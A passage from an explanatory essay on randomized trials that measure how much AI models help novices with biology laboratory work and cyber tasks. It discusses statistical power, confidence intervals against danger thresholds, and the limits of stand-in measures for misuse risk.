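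The design was weaker than the size of the gain suggests. Only ten novices did the six sets of written questions, a small sample however many questions they answered, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. Answers written with AI were also about 38 words longer, but length probably did not raise scores on most questions, which had fixed answers. In one of the other two sets, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that described the solution, and novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (53% against 58%). This suggests that AI helped mainly by finding information.

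AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one set of questions, the models scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. A person who knew when to trust the model could have gained more than these novices did. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps with physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly chose 77 to have AI as well as the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants taught themselves five basic laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The researchers avoided the problem of scoring text by measuring the samples that participants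 produced, and they did so without knowing who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Outside experts and forecasters had also expected AI to more than double the success rate, much as experts had expected AI to save METR's developers time. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

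Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of people with AI succeeded against 55% without it, just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but attendance, like finishing in the GitHub Copilot trial, came after random assignment. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The same people went through successive steps, so these results are not independent, and neither were those from Marcus's five tasks.

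The two 2026 trials used similar models and came to opposite conclusions, as the Copilot trial and METR's first trial had for programming. In both fields, AI helped most on short, well-defined problems that people could solve entirely on a computer. The 2026 trials also differed in their participants and measures, so the difference between computer and laboratory work may not explain the whole gap in their results.

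One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another cause, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models gave better advice, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Kemerer had the same worry about studies of CASE tools. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

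People in control groups can also use AI elsewhere, which makes AI look less helpful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the control group's computers, yet 4 of the 76 people admitted using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recorded all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere, a problem METR also had. Anthropic judges the risk against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, a baseline that becomes harder to recreate each year as search engines build in AI.

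### Reading a null result against a danger threshold

When a result is not statistically significant, the data would not be surprising if AI had no effect. The same data might also be unsurprising if AI had a dangerous effect, so someone deciding on safeguards has to compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would be dangerous.

In the laboratory trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose a government requires stricter safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial has not ruled out a doubling, because the upper end of the interval is above 2, even though the group with AI did slightly worse. If the threshold were a tripling, the same data would have ruled it out. If both groups had succeeded equally often, Hong and colleagues would have needed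 about 230 people in each group to bring the upper end down to 2.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also describes an average novice using models from mid-2025, so it does not put an upper bound on what skilled people could do with newer models.

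Researchers can only make such comparisons if somebody has set a threshold. OpenAI said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company for promising to act on "material uplift" without saying how much that is. Trials are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other AI companies.

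Anthropic set two thresholds for its 2025 trial. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and five times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift of 2.53 times is below the first threshold, but its uncertainty interval is wide. Anthropic reported each average score as plus or minus 13 points. The table gives the approximate interval for the uplift under three interpretations of that margin, assuming nine people in each group.

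| What the 13 points measure | 95% interval for the uplift |
|---|---|
| Spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 times |
| 95% margin of error of the average | 1.4 to 4.4 times |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 times |

The upper end is above 2.8 in every case, so the trial could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic also judged the result too close to rule out danger, and it released Opus 4 with stricter protections. This made sense because wrongly ruling out danger would do more harm than adding unnecessary protections.

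No model could have reached the higher threshold, a fivefold uplift, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative, a difference of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant 80 percentage points, because the largest possible difference was 75. High control-group scores hide uplift in the same way. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that showed no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so AI had little room to help.

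### Attacks on computer systems

Studies of people doing cyber tasks are less direct tests of dangerous uses. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts were better at recognising fraudulent emails and network intrusions with help from an AI assistant. Those are defensive skills, and AI may help people much less, or much more, with carrying out an attack than with spotting one.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents in capture-the-flag exercises, where people break into practice systems to find hidden text. A study of one person can show how a beginner uses the agents, but it cannot separate the agents' effect from that person's talent.

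Cyber tasks would suit a randomized trial better than biology does. In exercises where participants search a practice system for hidden text, they either find it or don't, so no expert has to score a written answer, and the attack harms nobody. Researchers could give each novice a set of unfamiliar exercises, randomly choose which ones allow AI, and also have AI agents attempt every exercise alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that AI developers report the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with intervals. If agents alone did as well as novices with agents, an attacker's lack of skill would no longer offer much protection. Real attacks could still be harder, because a practice system always contains a weakness to find, while a real one may not, and real defenders respond.

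### Where the comparison with programming breaks down

An employer cares about the total output of all its programmers, so the average effect of a coding tool is usually the right one to measure. But in misuse, the few most capable people matter most, because one successful attack could do enormous damage.

A trial that measures averages can miss a large benefit to a few talented people. Suppose 2% of people have the talent to succeed at a dangerous task, and AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 50% but does nothing for anyone else. The average success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, there is a 47% chance that nobody with AI succeeds. In that case the researchers would report no uplift, although AI had made the capable people ten times as likely to succeed. To detect such an effect, researchers could recruit more people with relevant skills, train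 them thoroughly in using AI, and compare how many in each group reach a high score. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind, but too few people reached the highest scores for it to be informative.

Volunteers also have different motives from attackers. They are paid, law-abiding and limited to fixed hours, whereas an attacker might work for years with accomplices, or lose interest after a week. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which may be harder than the work they tested. A stand-in task can therefore make an attack look easier or harder than it is.

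AI's effect on a whole attack can also differ greatly from its effect on each step. If an attack needs five steps and a person has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 8%, or 2.5 times as high. But if one step requires equipment the person cannot get, the chance stays at zero however much AI helps with the others.

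A software company can eventually check whether faster coding led to more finished products, but misuse researchers have no such check because biological attacks are so rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database with only 36 terrorist attacks using biological weapons in 50 years, out of more than 209,000 attacks of all kinds, and the typical biological attack killed nobody. If AI doubled the rate of biological attacks, researchers would need about ten years of records for a two in three chance of noticing the increase.

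Researchers can at least test whether one stand-in measure predicts another. The same volunteers could write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure and then carry it out, with AI randomly assigned to each person for both tasks or for neither. If AI raised plan scores but not the number of successful procedures, as separate trials so far suggest, trials that score only plans would overstate the danger from beginners.
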